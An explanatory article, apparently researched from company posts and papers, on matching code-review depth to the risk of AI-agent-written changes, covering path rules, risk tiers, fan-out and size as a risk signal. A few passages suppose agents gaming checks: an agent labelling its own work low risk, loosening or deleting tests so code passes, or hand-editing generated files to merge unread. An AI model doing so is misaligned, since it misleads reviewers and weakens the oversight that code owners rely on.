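# Matching the depth of code review to the risk of agent-written changes

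## What does it mean to match review to the risk of a change?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program before it is added. In risk-based code review, a team sorts edits by the harm they could do, lets the least dangerous ones through on automated checks, and keeps careful human reading for the rest. This has become urgent because AI systems now write code faster than people can read it.

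### One change, from submission to rollout

Suppose a developer at an online shop wants the login page to lock an account after ten wrong passwords. She gives the job to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and submits code with little or no human typing. The agent edits three files, adds a test and submits a change, which is a proposed set of edits to a code repository. Users of the code-hosting site GitHub call this a pull request (PR), and engineers at Meta call it a diff.

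Submitting a change starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds the program and runs its tests. A pass means that the program still builds and the existing tests still succeed. It is not evidence about anything those tests don't cover, such as whether a stranger could now lock customers out of their accounts by entering ten wrong passwords for each one.

The next step is review, in which a colleague reads the change, comments, and either approves it or asks for a revision. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators may let Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires. The option is off by default, and administrators can restrict it with a path rule, which determines how a change is treated from the location or name of its files. This is called auto-approve,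 because software gives the required approval but a person or another mechanism still merges the change into the main code. Under auto-merge, the change enters the main code with no human action after submission. The tool in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reads large or complex changes more deeply than trivial ones, but leaves approval to a human. A team may also choose deferred review, in which a human reads the change after it has merged.

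After the merge, the team releases the change, often as a staged rollout, in which the new version goes to a small share of machines or users first and the team widens the release only if nothing breaks. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, where engineers then watch logs and other signals so that they can roll back quickly. If the account lock malfunctions, the shop's team can submit a revert, a later change that undoes the earlier one. If customers are already locked out, the shop may also have a production incident, a failure in the running service that the organisation formally records.

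### Why uniform review is under strain

When more changes arrive, machines can run more tests and staged rollouts, but reviewers have the same hours as before. Adams and colleagues report that over one year at Meta, the number of significant lines in each human-landed diff ("landed" is Meta's word for merged) rose by 105.9%, and the number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute over 80% of that growth to AI agents. Together, the two figures suggest that the lines each developer sends for review roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), though this is only a rough guide because the line count covers human-landed diffs alone. They also report that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same period, but they don't say by how much. They had some reason to stress the backlog, since their paper presents RADAR, Meta's system for landing low-risk changes automatically.

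*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is an outside study of 196,212 pull requests at another company, a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Quality did not visibly collapse, as the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. But He, Agarwal and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and that a growing total dilutes the revert share.

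*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the others. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention but doesn't prove it, because cleaner code would also get fewer comments.

More worryingly, risky changes often go unreviewed too. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that alter both a program and the infrastructure that builds and runs it, which few engineers would call safe. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them merged with no human inspection. A person usually still authorises the merge, and *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) counted only 54 merges (0.07%) that automation had authorised. But a person can authorise a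 merge without reading the change. When reviewers run out of time, some changes go unread whatever the policy requires, and a risk-based policy at least lets the team choose which ones.

### Probability, blast radius and reversibility

"Risk" here covers three things. The first is the probability that the change contains a harmful fault. The second is the change's blast radius, or how many users and systems and how much data a fault can harm before someone stops it. The third is reversibility, or how quickly and completely the team can undo the effects.

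The changes most likely to contain mistakes aren't always the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. An agent's rewrite of an internal sales chart may well contain a mistake, but only six people look at the chart, and a revert restores it in minutes. A one-line edit to the code that charges customers' cards is easy to get right, but a mistake there could bill every customer twice, and reverting the code would not refund them.

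Engineers can shrink a change's blast radius and make it easier to reverse without reading more code. A staged rollout limits how many users a fault reaches. A feature flag, which can turn off a piece of code without a new release, makes the fault quick to undo. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how one software company relies on such measures. Merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74. Incidents also rose, from a 2024 baseline of about 18.5 a quarter to 32 and then 53 in the first two quarters of 2026. The company says it aims to keep each failure easy to contain, and it reports no spectacular failure caused by AI. This is the company's own assessment, and the incidents still put real strain on the staff who handled them.

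Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, builds a whole review policy on these two parts of risk, under the principle "Authority follows blast radius and reversibility." In his framework every component of a system has a written specification, which separates its contract (what it promises to other components) from its internal design. Changes to contracts, to the system's structure or to system-wide rules reach far and are hard to take back. Changes to internal design are local and reversible. Each change then meets one of three gates:

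- **HARD**: a human must approve before the merge, for instance when a change breaks an existing contract.
- **SOFT**: the agent may proceed and a human review follows asynchronously, for instance when a change only adds to a contract.
- **AUTO**: no human takes part, for instance when an agent tidies the internals of one component.

In Grabowski's worked example, a change adds discount codes to a shop's checkout. It creates a new component and only adds to the contract, so it passes the SOFT gate and a human receives a notification.

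The framework is a design without measurements. It uses the contract as a proxy for blast radius, but a change can have a large blast radius without altering the contract. If an agent changes how the login component compares passwords, the contract stays the same and the AUTO gate applies, yet a mistake could let anyone into any account. The gates also don't depend on how likely a fault is.

### When review is worth its cost

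A simple decision rule brings probability back in. Human review pays when

p × L × c > R

Here p is the probability of a harmful fault, L is the loss if the fault gets through (blast radius and reversibility together determine it), c is the chance that a reviewer catches the fault, and R is the cost of reviewing.

The rule follows from comparing two choices. If the team merges at once, its expected loss is p × L. If it reviews first, it incurs R, and the reviewer still misses the fault with probability 1 − c, so the expected total is R + p × (1 − c) × L. Review is the better choice when that total is below p × L, which rearranges to the rule above. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for deciding which machine-read fields of a financial document a person should check. It concludes that no single confidence threshold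 is best for all fields when errors cause losses of different sizes. By the same reasoning, no single review depth is best for all code.

People tend to forget c. If a reviewer approves changes without reading them, c is near zero, and review is not worth doing no matter how large the possible loss is.

The table below applies the rule to two changes. All inputs are assumptions, including a reviewer rate of $120 an hour. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) provides a rough reference for reading speed and catch rate. It reports that peer review in one organisation covered a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of defects. That percentage is for defects in general, so it is probably too high for a subtle security fault.

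| Assumed input | Documentation fix, 10 lines | Authentication change, 200 lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p, probability of a harmful fault | 0.1% | 1% |
| L, loss if it gets through | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| c, chance that the reviewer catches it | 68% | 68% |
| **p × L × c** | **$0.68** | **$3,400** |
| **R, cost of reviewing** | **$10 (5 minutes)** | **$120 (1 hour)** |
| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

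The inputs could be badly wrong without changing either answer. Reviewing the authentication change would still be worth the cost if the reviewer caught only 3% of harmful faults. Reviewing the documentation fix would not be worth the cost unless p were at least about 1.5%, fifteen times the assumed value. The decision is harder for changes between these two. For an ordinary feature with a p of 1%, an L of $5,000 and half an hour of reading, review would save an expected $34 and cost $60. Doubling p would make review worthwhile, and nobody knows p to within a factor of two.

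The same calculation can justify a second reviewer. After one review of the authentication change, 32% of the harmful faults remain, so a second reviewer with the same catch rate would save about $1,090 and cost another $120. The saving would be smaller if both reviewers tend to miss the same faults, which may well be the case.

R includes reading time, the delay to the change and whatever the reviewer would have read instead. It also depends on how the change is submitted. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and distinguished correctness from what they call reviewability. A correct change can still be hard to review if it comes without a rationale, test evidence or an accountable maintainer. The rule also leaves out some benefits of review, because p × L × c doesn't include the better designs reviewers suggest or what they learn about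 how the code works.

### A four-tier policy

Teams use risk tiers rather than doing this calculation for every change. Each tier is a class of changes that all receive the same depth of review. Teams assign a change to a tier based on the files it touches, its size, or a risk score, which is a model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause harm.

| Tier | Kind of change | Review | Assumption behind it |
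| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Documentation | Auto-merge once CI passes | A mistake harms few people and is easy to correct |
| 2 | Tests, configuration | Auto-approve after CI and an automated review; deferred human review | Edits are small and a revert undoes them |
| 3 | Application code | One human reviewer before the merge | Faults are fairly likely, but the harm usually has limits |
| 4 | Authentication, payment and infrastructure code | Two human reviewers, one of them an owner of the code, then a staged rollout | A fault can reach every user and may be impossible to undo |

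The table is an illustration, and its rows will be checked against later evidence. The second row seems the most likely to be wrong, because it assumes that a short edit to a configuration file can do only limited damage.

There is wide agreement that a person should approve changes in the table's bottom row. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which proposes that agents take over most approvals, reserves human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture choices and regulated code. People disagree about which higher rows need less human review, and whether humans should stop reviewing those changes completely. According to Buenahora's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (2026), each pull request at the software vendor Cortex gets a label recommending minimal, low, medium or high human effort, and a person signs off on every one.

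### False lows and false highs

Any policy that matches review to risk will put some changes in the wrong tier. A team may classify a risky change as low risk (a false low) or a safe change as high risk (a false high). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), which proposes "Fast Lanes" and "High-Risk Lanes" for pull requests, describes false lows as potentially the scheme's critical drawback, because a risky change may skip the rigorous review it needs.

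In the worked example, sending the documentation fix to a reviewer wastes about $9. Merging the authentication change unread saves $120 of reviewing but gives up $3,400 of expected protection, a net loss of about $3,280. On these assumptions, one false low costs as much as 350 false highs. A false low is also harder to notice. Authors complain about a needless wait, but 99 in 100 of those unread authentication changes would do no harm, so skipping the review would usually look like the correct decision.

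Not every change belongs in the top tier. Those 350 needless reviews take about 29 hours, which leaves less time for authentication code, and a hurried reviewer catches less. If a wrong approval is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, a team should approve a change only when it is at least 91% sure (10/11) that the change is safe, compared with 50% when the two errors are equally harmful. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) applied a similar tenfold weighting to probability estimates from AI code reviewers. The estimates they had given under equal weighting cleared at most 2.25% of the candidates at the stricter cut-off, which would send nearly every change back to human review.

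## How can a rule classify a change by the files it touches?

The easiest way to assign a change to a tier is by the location of its files. Most teams keep documentation, tests and payment code in separate folders, so the list of changed files is a fair first guide to what the change could break. A path rule takes almost no compute and always assigns the same files to the same tier. Anyone who disagrees with the result can look up which line of the rule produced it.

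Teams already commonly route reviews by file path. On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS matches file patterns to the people responsible for those files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced a stricter option that lets an administrator require a set number of approvals from a named team whenever a change touches certain files. GitHub's example requires two approvals from one team for changes to workflow files, which control automated jobs such as CI, and to YAML files, a common configuration format. An organisation can enforce one such rule across all its repositories.

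### From file paths to a tier

A path rule classifies a change in three steps:

1. List every file that the change adds, edits, moves or deletes.
2. Compare each file's path with the patterns in the policy, and give the file the highest tier among the patterns it matches. A file that matches nothing gets a default tier.
3. Give the whole change the highest tier of any file in it.

A short policy for the online shop might look like this. It uses the four tiers from the earlier table, which run from auto-merge (tier 1) to two human reviewers (tier 4).

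```
unmatched files       tier 3
docs/**               tier 1
tests/**              tier 2
config/**             tier 2
src/**                tier 3
src/auth/**           tier 4
src/payments/**       tier 4
infra/**              tier 4
review-policy.txt     tier 4
```

The two asterisks match anything inside the folder, at any depth. A file in `src/auth` matches both `src/**` and `src/auth/**`, so it gets tier 4. Some tools apply the last matching line instead, so a broad pattern at the bottom of the file can cancel a narrow one above it. The final line protects the policy itself. Without it, an author could lower the tier of the payment folder in a change that only one person reads. The tool should also take the policy from the main code and ignore edits to it in the change under review, so that an author can't lower a tier and benefit from it in the same change.

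Four changes show what the policy gets right and wrong:

| Change | Tiers of its files | Tier of the change | Is that right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typo in `docs/returns-guide.md` | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One line in `src/shared/money.js`, which rounds prices | 3 | 3 | Probably too low |
| `src/auth/session.js` renamed to `src/accounts/session.js` | 4 (old path), 3 (new path) | 4 if the tool checks both paths, 3 if it checks only the new one | Only if the tool checks both |
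| 30 files in `tests/` and one in `src/payments/` | 2 (30 files), 4 (one file) | 4 | Yes |

The mixed change shows why the rule takes the highest tier. The average tier of its 31 files is 2.06, so a rule based on averages would let the payment edit merge before anyone read it, and so would a majority vote. The drawback is that two reviewers must now review all 31 files, though only one file needs both of them. The author can submit the tests separately if they are unrelated to payments, but tests of the payment code should stay with it, because reviewers need to check whether the author loosened a test to make the new code pass.

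The rename is harder to classify. Git, the version-control program that GitHub is built on, doesn't record renames. It infers one when a deleted file and a new file have similar contents. A tool that reads only the new path would send the change to a single reviewer. Even if two people review the rename, later edits to the file will need only one reviewer, because the code that keeps customers logged in is now outside `src/auth`. Whoever reviews the rename should ask the author to add the new path to the policy.

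### Danger lists and safe lists

The most important rule in the policy is probably the default for files that match no listed path. A team can list its dangerous paths and treat everything else as low risk, or list its safe paths and treat everything else as high risk. Both approaches can classify every existing file identically, but when someone creates a folder that neither list mentions, the first treats its files as low risk and the second treats them as high risk.

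Suppose the shop adds 20 folders in a year and nobody updates the policy. Two hold sensitive code, such as the code for gift card balances, ten hold ordinary application code, and eight hold documentation and tests. Under a danger list, changes to all 20 merge without human review, including changes to the 12 that contain application code. Under a safe list, a human reviews changes to all 20, even though the eight folders of documentation and tests don't need it. In the earlier cost example, one unread authentication change cost as much as 350 needless reviews, so mistakes under the safe list cost far less.

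Authors' complaints about needless waits can make a safe list less safe, though, because the easiest way to end the complaints is to add a broader pattern. Kalinga (2026), in *How to bypass PR review requirements*, asked other users of Atlassian's developer tools how to exempt any change that only touches files named `config.json`, anywhere in the repository. One example was `env/prod/config.json`, whose path suggests it holds settings for the live service. A pattern that matches only the file's name treats those settings the same as a prototype's.

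Lists of owners similarly become harder to use as more people join a project. balintbrews, in *Simplify Code Owners configuration*, proposed making every section of one CODEOWNERS file optional and letting any maintainer approve a change. The project, hosted by the makers of the Drupal web publishing system, had more maintainers and more parallel work than before. Under the proposal, each change would still need one approval from someone other than its author, but that person might not know that part of the code.

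A danger list does less harm when changes to unlisted paths still get a human reviewer. Bernstein's *Code Review Process*, from a small open-source project, requires one approving review for all non-trivial changes and two for changes to listed security-sensitive paths. If the maintainers forget to list a path, non-trivial changes to it still get one review. The shop's policy also protects against omissions. It uses a safe list to decide which changes can merge without a human and a danger list to decide which need a second reviewer, so the gift card folder gets one reviewer until someone adds it to the danger list.

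Software can also combine a path list with a different kind of classifier. At the web-hosting company Vercel, a language model sorts changes into high and low risk. Like a danger list, it defaults to low when it finds no evidence of risk in the code. But Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* also describes a fixed rule that overrides the model and sends any change to a path protected by CODEOWNERS to a human. This rule does not cover risky files that are missing from the list of protected paths.

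A trial run can find the gaps in either kind of list with little effort. cubic's *Auto approval*, the documentation for a commercial AI reviewer, describes a "shadow" setting that shows which changes the tool would approve, but doesn't approve them. Teams can also write a safe list, such as approving only tests and documentation, or list paths where the tool must never approve changes, such as migrations and infrastructure. Running the shop's policy in shadow mode for a month would turn up the folders that match no pattern, but not folders that nobody has created yet.

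### What a path leaves out

The location of a piece of code is often a poor guide to what controls it. The shop's limit of ten wrong passwords, for example, might be a value in a database that staff can edit from an administration page. If someone sets the limit to one, many customers will lock themselves out, and no path rule will apply because no file has changed.

Feature flags have the same problem. Vercel counts feature flags that are turned off as low risk, which is reasonable at merge time if the flag keeps the new code from running. The risk comes when someone turns the flag on, perhaps weeks later and from a dashboard. A team that reviews switched-off code lightly therefore needs a check when someone turns it on, or nobody may ever review the code with its real effects in mind.

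Coding agents are poorly placed to notice such connections. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' pull requests. GitHub warns that agents don't know a system's past incidents or the operating limits that exist only outside the repository. A path rule doesn't contain that information either, unless someone who remembers an incident adds the path that caused it.

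A path rule can require too much or too little review of generated files, which a program writes from a shorter source file. Changing one line in the source can alter thousands of generated lines, and reading those is mostly a waste of time. A team might therefore put `generated/**` in tier 1, but then an agent could edit a generated file by hand and merge the result unread. CI can catch such edits by running the generator again and comparing the output with the submitted file. If the two are identical, the reviewer can concentrate on the source. If they differ, someone has edited the file or used another version of the generator, and a person should find out which.

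Deletions are harder to judge from a path, because the same path can mean opposite things. Adding a file to `tests/` usually increases the protection that CI gives, and deleting one reduces it, but the shop's policy puts both changes in tier 2. GitHub's guide, as @IT reports, advises reviewers to ask for an explicit justification when an agent's change deletes, renames or skips tests. LinearB's *PR policy setting*, from a company that sells workflow software, includes an automation that labels changes which delete files. A label doesn't require anyone to review the change, but a path rule can use the same information to raise the tier. Three extra lines would cover these cases in the shop's policy:

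```
generated/**          tier 1 if CI reproduces the file exactly, otherwise tier 3
delete tests/**       tier 3
move any file         the higher of the tiers for the old and new paths
```

### Counting the services that depend on a file

None of those lines helps with `money.js`, the shared file that rounds prices. Its path looks like ordinary application code, but a mistake in it would affect every part of the shop that handles money. Engineers use the term fan-out when many components depend on one piece of code like this.

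Some teams rely on people to judge how much other code a change affects. typescript-eslint's *Pull Requests*, the contribution guide for a tool that checks TypeScript code, requires more approval for changes with wider effects. An internal refactor that spans several packages needs approval from two committers or one maintainer. A significant refactor that affects multiple projects and the public interface needs approval from two maintainers. This works if somebody recognises how far a change reaches, which is difficult for a one-line edit.

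Software can do the counting with a dependency graph, a map of which files use which other files. When one file loads code from another, programmers say that it imports it, and each import becomes an arrow in the graph. To measure the fan-out of a changed file, the tool follows the arrows backwards, first to the files that import it, then to the files that import those, until it reaches the services that the team runs. It counts each service once. The tier of the file is then

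tier(f) = max(path tier of f, fan-out tier of f)

Suppose that `pricing.js` and `invoice.js` both import `money.js`. The storefront, cart and checkout services import `pricing.js`, and the checkout, billing and refund services import `invoice.js`. Five services therefore depend on `money.js`, counting checkout once. If the team sets tier 4 at four or more dependent services, the one-line edit now gets two reviewers. A tool that looked only at direct imports would have found the two files but none of the services.

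The threshold of four is arbitrary. Each team would have to choose its own, perhaps by checking which past incidents began in shared files and how many services depended on each file. Counting services also gives each one the same weight, even though a fault in checkout could do far more damage than faults in five internal reports. A better measure would add up the expected loss for each dependent service, but few teams could estimate those losses with much confidence.

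A graph of imports also misses some dependencies. If the shop runs login as a separate service, the other services contact it over the network and import none of its files. The graph would show one dependent service for code that every customer needs. It would also miss the dependency between two services that share a database table. The formula therefore takes the maximum, so a high count can raise a file's tier but a low count can't lower it. `src/auth/**` stays in tier 4 whatever the graph shows.

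The rule can also require more review than a change needs, which is a nuisance. Almost every service imports the code that writes log messages, so correcting the spelling of one message would require two reviewers. If such changes are common, the team will soon want an exception for the logging code, and exceptions tend to grow, as Kalinga's request illustrates. A narrower exception, for edits that alter only comments or message text, would be safer but requires a tool that examines the code as well as the file's location.

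### Ona's six criteria

Ona, a company that sells cloud environments for coding agents, published a working policy that goes some way beyond paths. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, lists six criteria, and a change counts as low risk only if it meets all of them:

1. It adds and deletes fewer than 1,000 lines in total.
2. It doesn't add or modify protobuf definitions, which set the format of the messages that services exchange.
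3. It doesn't add or modify a database migration, a script that alters the structure or contents of a database.
4. It doesn't change infrastructure or CI configuration.
5. It doesn't change authentication or authorisation logic.
6. It doesn't change audit logging or monitoring.

An AI agent reviews every change against the six criteria on the list. If the change meets all six and the agent has no other concern, the agent approves it and explains its reasoning for each criterion. Otherwise the change goes to a human reviewer. A person always performs the merge, even when the agent has approved the change.

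A path rule could apply some of these criteria without any AI. Protobuf definitions have their own file extension, and migrations and CI configuration usually have their own folders. Authentication logic and audit logging are harder to identify by path, because a permission check or a line that writes to an audit log can appear in any file. For those, Ona relies on the agent to recognise what the code does.

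Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own changes as low risk because, Stark says, it would tempt them to game the system. An engineer who wants to finish sooner has an incentive to call a change small and safe, and usually believes it is. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that labels its own work, and Ona's reviewing agent runs in an isolated environment with its own context. Authors can still influence the result by how they divide up their work. Stark reports that engineers now tend to make smaller changes, since large ones are more likely to need human review, and he considers this a benefit.

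Ona also restricts who can alter the policy. The platform team owns the classification software, and changes to the criteria or the agent's instructions need explicit approval from the head of product design and engineering. Replacing the underlying AI model counts as a material change to the policy. That seems right, because a new model could classify different code as "authentication logic" under the same criteria.

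The list is structured as a danger list. Apart from the size limit, each criterion rules out a particular kind of change, and any other kind can go through. The list doesn't mention payments or other business logic, so the one-line edit to `money.js` would meet all six criteria, and a human would review it only if the agent noticed a problem. This may suit Ona's product, but another company that copied the list would need to add several criteria.

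The evidence for the criteria is also weaker than it looks. Ona's team spent two weeks tracking which changes human reviewers had approved without adding anything, found that these were mostly small and touched nothing sensitive, and wrote the policy to match. But as with the falling comment rates described earlier, reviewers may have added nothing because they were tired or because the changes were harmless.

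It is unclear whether the policy still applies. Ona restated the six criteria in an event notice, *Background Agents Virtual Summit, May 6*. According to Landgraf, in *Ona is joining OpenAI*, the company agreed in June 2026 to join OpenAI and became part of it on August 10. There seems to be no later public statement of how the team reviews its changes, so the criteria are best read as Ona's practice in spring 2026.

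### Camunda's exception

Camunda makes software for automating business processes. Under its *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, a second person reviews every change by default, except low-risk changes that have already had an AI review. The exception covers documentation, typos and other small errors, adjustments to internal tools, configuration changes, and "linear fixes to CI jobs and release processes". Camunda doesn't define "linear", but it presumably means straightforward.

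This is a safe list, because everything it doesn't mention needs a second person. Camunda singles out changes that affect production or business logic as ones that must have human review. Neither policy is stricter than the other across the board:

| Change | Ona | Camunda |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typo in documentation | Agent may approve | No second person needed |
| Simple fix to a CI job | Human review | No second person needed |
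| Configuration of infrastructure | Human review | Apparently no second person needed |
| Short edit to business logic | Agent may approve | Human review |
| Change to authentication logic | Human review | Human review |

The third row is uncertain because Camunda's wording is inconsistent. Its list includes "configuration changes" without any limit, but a configuration change can affect production, where Camunda requires a second person. An engineer in a hurry could, in good faith, read the exception either way. Camunda also doesn't specify who decides whether a change is low risk, which probably leaves the decision to the author. Ona bans self-classification to prevent this.

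Camunda's exception makes more sense given that it appears among the processes of the team that maintains the company's shared build and release systems. The people using it may well know those systems best. Camunda's *Collaboration Guidelines* require other teams to involve that team before changing shared CI infrastructure or the release process. The team therefore seems to assume that an expert's small CI fix, checked by an AI reviewer, is unlikely to be wrong and easy to correct if it is.

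The second half of that assumption is true of some CI faults but not others. If a fix breaks the build, everyone notices within minutes. This can still be serious, and Camunda's *Processes* gives the highest severity level to problems that block CI on the main code or block a release. But if a fix makes a failing job pass by skipping the test that failed, nobody gets an error message, and every later change merges with less protection than its author thinks. Ona's exclusion of CI configuration makes sense if silent faults like this are the main worry, and so does its exclusion of monitoring, where a fault can hide other faults.

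Camunda's exception may no longer apply either. It was on the company's site in April 2026, but in June it wasn't on the *Processes* page, which collects procedures for the same repository. Camunda may have withdrawn or moved the exception, or it may never have been on that page.

Another Camunda team is more cautious. It maintains the Helm charts, packages of configuration that customers use to install Camunda's software on their own systems. An AI reviewer labels each change to show whether it needs human review, using `ai-review-sufficient` for those that don't. Even so, Camunda's *Maintainer guide* requires a team member to approve every change before it merges.

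## Does the size of a change show how risky it is?

Counting lines takes even less work than listing paths, and some teams, such as Ona with its limit of 1,000 lines, treat the count as a measure of risk. Arguments for such limits often mix up three claims: that a larger change is more likely to contain a fault, that it is harder to review well, and that it does more damage when it goes wrong. In the earlier rule p × L × c > R, the first claim concerns the probability of a fault (p), the second the catch rate and cost of review (c and R), and the third the loss (L). There is good evidence for the first claim, weaker evidence for the second and very little for the third.

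### Larger changes are more likely to contain a fault

Mockus and Weiss (2000) studied changes to the software of the 5ESS, a large telephone switch. Purushothaman and Perry, in *Towards Understanding Software Evolution*, summarise the finding that the probability of failure rose with the number of lines added, subsystems touched and separate changes involved.

Purushothaman and Perry then studied the smallest changes to the same product, using the history of a subsystem with nearly two million lines. They counted a one-line change as an error if a later bug fix altered the same line. By this measure, fewer than 4% of one-line changes introduced an error, whereas an industry expert had estimated 50%. One-line changes made up nearly a tenth of about 72,000 recorded changes, so even at this low rate, up to about 290 of them introduced errors.

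Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (2013), examined more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. For most projects, they traced the lines repaired by each bug fix back to the change that had last altered them, and labelled that change defect-inducing. In both groups of projects, risk rose with the number of files a change touched and with the number of lines it added relative to the length of those files. Their model caught 64% of the defect-inducing changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were defect-inducing. The defect-inducing changes it missed tended to touch few files. A rule based on size alone would probably miss even more of these, because it would use no other information about the change.

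The length of the existing code matters because a 50-line edit replaces most of a 60-line file but only 1% of a 5,000-line one. In *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), Nagappan and Ball tested how well absolute and relative measures of change explained the number of defects per thousand lines in 2,465 compiled components of Windows Server 2003 after an update. Absolute measures, such as the number of lines changed, explained about 5% of the variation. The share of a component's lines that had changed was a much better guide. Its rank correlation with defects per thousand lines was 0.88, where 1 would mean that both measures put the components in the same order.

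Part of that match may be an artefact, since both numbers are divided by the component's length. Nagappan and Ball also measured whole components between two releases, not single changes. Of their eight relative measures, the number of lines per edit was the closest to the size of a change, and it had the weakest correlation, at 0.26.

A large change also takes longer to read, which complicates the advice to start with the riskiest changes. Kamei and colleagues asked how many defect-inducing changes reviewers would reach if they could read only 20% of all changed lines. Reading in random order would reach 20%. Starting with the changes predicted most likely to be faulty reached only 5% in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, presumably because a few very large changes used up the reading time. Ranking changes by predicted risk per line reached 28% and 43%. The scoring somewhat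 favours small changes, because it counts a change with ten defects the same as a change with one. Still, a team with too few reviewers shouldn't simply give them the biggest changes.

All this evidence predates coding agents. When a person types every line, a long change usually involves many separate decisions. An agent can easily add 500 lines of repetitive tests, so length may now be a weaker sign of difficulty. A fixed size threshold also catches more changes as changes grow. Lines per human-landed diff at Meta doubled in one year, so a limit that once caught unusually large changes could soon catch ordinary ones.

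### Larger changes are harder to review well

The usual advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a SmartBear study of code review at Cisco. The study measured review quality by the number of defects reported per thousand lines, which was lower for large changes. Reviewers may well have lost concentration, but the result would look the same if large changes had fewer defects per line to begin with, perhaps because they contained more boilerplate. SmartBear also had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells review software, and Cisco's reviewers may not be typical. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the exact numbers is weak.

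Reading time is less uncertain. At the earlier rate of about 200 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change takes ten hours. Few reviewers will spend that long, and c falls when they skim.

Splitting a large change into smaller ones can make it harder to review. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, required small pull requests for two years and kept changes to a couple of hundred lines. *Why we got rid of our small-PR rule* (2026) explains why the company stopped. An agent typically writes a whole feature at once, including the database change, the service, the tests and the web page. When Rootly asked agents to divide features into a series of pull requests, some referred to code that hadn't been merged yet, and comments on the second pull request often depended on a decision in the fourth. Reviewers still had to understand the whole feature, and they had to switch between five browser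 tabs to do it.

*Build Wide, Ship Narrow*, a post on a personal blog, recommends splitting agents' work into small pull requests. Its author finds problems while splitting the work, and says the user interface pull requests then take minutes to read. The ones with new data models and trust boundaries stay large, so reviewers can concentrate on those.

Neither account includes measurements of review quality. They may also disagree less than they seem to, because Rootly's pull requests made sense only together, while the blog post describes separating code that needs close attention from code that doesn't. Splitting a change probably helps when a reviewer can judge each part without opening the others.

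*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes Diff Vader, an AI reviewer at the backup company Rewind that sends changes above roughly 10,000 lines to a human instead of reviewing them. North explains that this limit is about attention, not risk, since neither a person nor a model can keep that much code in mind. If so, a human reviewer is an odd choice, because reading 10,000 lines at 200 lines an hour would take 50 hours. Returning the change to its author to split up would make more sense.

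### Larger changes don't reliably do more damage

North's main example is a twelve-line migration that adds an index (a lookup structure that speeds up searches) to a table with 50 million rows. While the database builds the index, other programs may be unable to write to the table, and with that many rows the wait can be long enough to take the service down. His opposite example, which he considers almost free of risk, is a 3,000-line change that regenerates an API client (the code through which one program calls another) from an updated description.

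The decision rule shows why size is misleading here. Suppose the migration has a 2% chance of blocking the table, which would cost $200,000, and a reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing the problem. Half an hour of review costs $60 and saves an expected $2,000. Suppose the regenerated client has a 0.5% chance of a fault that would cost $2,000. Reading all of it would cost $1,800 and save an expected $10, even if the reviewer caught every fault.

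The client is only that safe if the description it's generated from is correct. If someone removes a field that the checkout still needs, the generator will remove it from the client too. The migration is also a hypothetical example. North credits Rootly with the idea of grading by risk, and Rootly's post has a 12-line index change on a table of the same size, so the two posts shouldn't count as separate evidence.

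In *Stop trying to review AI's code faster*, Rousseau (2026), Rootly's co-founder and chief technology officer (InfoQ, 2026), describes an agent that helped move the company's feature flags to a new provider. The agent switched one wrong flag in the wrong system, and a feature stayed broken for hours, though only in staging, a rehearsal copy of the service. Purushothaman and Perry cite a far worse case, in which changing a single character cost a company $1.6 billion.

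Such stories show that a small change can do great damage, but not how often this happens. Kamei and colleagues couldn't answer that either, because they gave every defect the same weight. They did so mainly because the severity ratings in bug reports tend to be unreliable. North's statement that risk has "almost nothing to do with" line count goes too far, because size does affect p, even if it is a poor guide to L.

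Rootly now labels each pull request as low, medium or high risk. A 3,000-line feature can be low risk if a flag keeps it switched off, it contains no migration or change to a shared contract, and the company's own staff will use it first. The 12-line index change is high risk, so Rootly reviews it carefully, releases it outside busy hours and has someone watch a dashboard. Every pull request also needs a plan for undoing it.

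These questions are much closer to L than a line count is, but answering them requires judgement. Under Rootly's checklist, the author adds the label, a kind of self-classification that Ona bans, although an AI reviewer at Rootly also assesses the risk. Rootly gives no incident figures from before and after the switch, so it is hard to know whether dropping the size rule did any harm.

The length of a change also has little to do with how far a fault spreads. Honeycomb releases new code about once an hour, so it can usually replace a bad change within the hour. But each release goes to every user at once, regardless of how many new lines it contains.

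### Cloudflare's tiers

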